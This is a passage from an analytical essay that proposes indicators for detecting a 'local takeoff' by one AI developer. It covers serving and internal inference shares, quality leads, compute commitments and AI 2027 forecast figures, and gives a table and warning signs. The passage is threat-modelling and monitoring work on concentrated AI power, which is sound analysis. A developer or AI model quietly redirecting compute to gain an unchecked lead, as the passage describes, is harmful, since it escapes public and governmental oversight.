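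Most of the chips Anthropic uses belong to partners. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for capacity "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. These commitments would be a heavy burden without customers, but they also give Anthropic a claim on the machines. A more immediate danger is that SpaceXAI can cancel its lease on 90 days' notice.

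A developer can't redirect machines that a cloud company uses to run the developer's models for the cloud company's own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting these machines would raise Anthropic's computing total by roughly 25%. If 4 of the 20 units in the example were such machines, the developer would have 16 research units instead of 20. Its share of research labour would be 80% if the cloud company kept using those 4 for ordinary customers, and 67% if the cloud company used them for its own AI research.

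Governments might also intervene. Forethought thinks a government would have strong national security reasons to stop a company from turning an AI lead into industrial power. The 2026 order on Fable 5 showed that the US government can act on a private model within a day.

A gradual move would avoid most of these obstacles. In the AI 2027 forecast, the leading company reduces the share of its computing that serves outside users from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. Because its total computing grows, those users still get about 25 times as much as before. The share for running AI researchers rises from 1% to 6%, or about 360 times as much computing. Customers would have little reason to complain, and the company's published token count would keep rising.

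### A proposed guide to reading the shares

There is no established standard for reading these measures together. The guide below is a proposal, and its cut-offs are untested judgements. "Serving share" is the developer's share of inference for outside users. "Internal share" is its share of all inference used for AI research worldwide. "Quality lead" is the time rivals need to match the developer's best model, whether or not that model has been released.

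| Serving share | Internal share | Quality lead | Points towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | Over half | Over a year | Local takeoff |
| Flat or falling | Rising towards half | Growing | Early stage of a local takeoff |
| Under 5% | Under 5% | Over a year | Possible local takeoff that shares would miss |
| Over half | Similar to rivals' | Under six months | Global takeoff with one dominant seller |
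| Under a quarter | Under a quarter | Under six months | Global takeoff, if true of every developer |

Internal share gets the most weight because the developer chooses the tasks and keeps the results. A large serving share alone shows that many people depend on a developer, but they can leave if good alternatives are available. The third row covers the small team discussed in the 2008 debate. The two quality cut-offs are roughly Z.ai's lag behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tests and twice that lag.

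A short lead is weaker evidence against a local takeoff if AI research is already moving very fast. Six months at the 2,000-fold speed-up in the AI 2027 scenario would be an enormous advantage, so an analyst would have to shorten the cut-offs as research sped up.

### Changes that would count as a warning

One quarter's figures can reflect a free offer, a new model or an expensive short-term contract. Waiting too long is also risky, because AI 2027's agents go from superhuman programmers to superintelligence within four quarters, and companies take a month or so to publish their accounts. The proposed rule is therefore to look for changes that continue for two successive quarters at the same developer:

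- Rivals take longer to match its best model than they did before.
- Work other than serving takes a growing portion of its computing, even though customers want more than it can supply.
- It keeps its best model internal, or limits it to chosen partners, for longer than it did with the previous one.
- Its share of the world's AI chips grows faster than the 1.5-fold a year that AI 2027 predicts for the leading company.
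- It raises prices for the same quality of work without losing customers.

A warning should require a growing quality lead and at least one of the other changes. Without the first requirement, Anthropic might have set off a false alarm in 2026. It used a growing portion of its computing for work other than serving, despite unmet demand, and it limited access to a top model, Mythos. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave partners such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase privileged access to the model so that they could defend their systems. A safety precaution like this can look the same from outside as an attempt to keep an advantage. But Anthropic's quality lead did not grow, since OpenAI's Astra was ahead of Anthropic's best public model by September.
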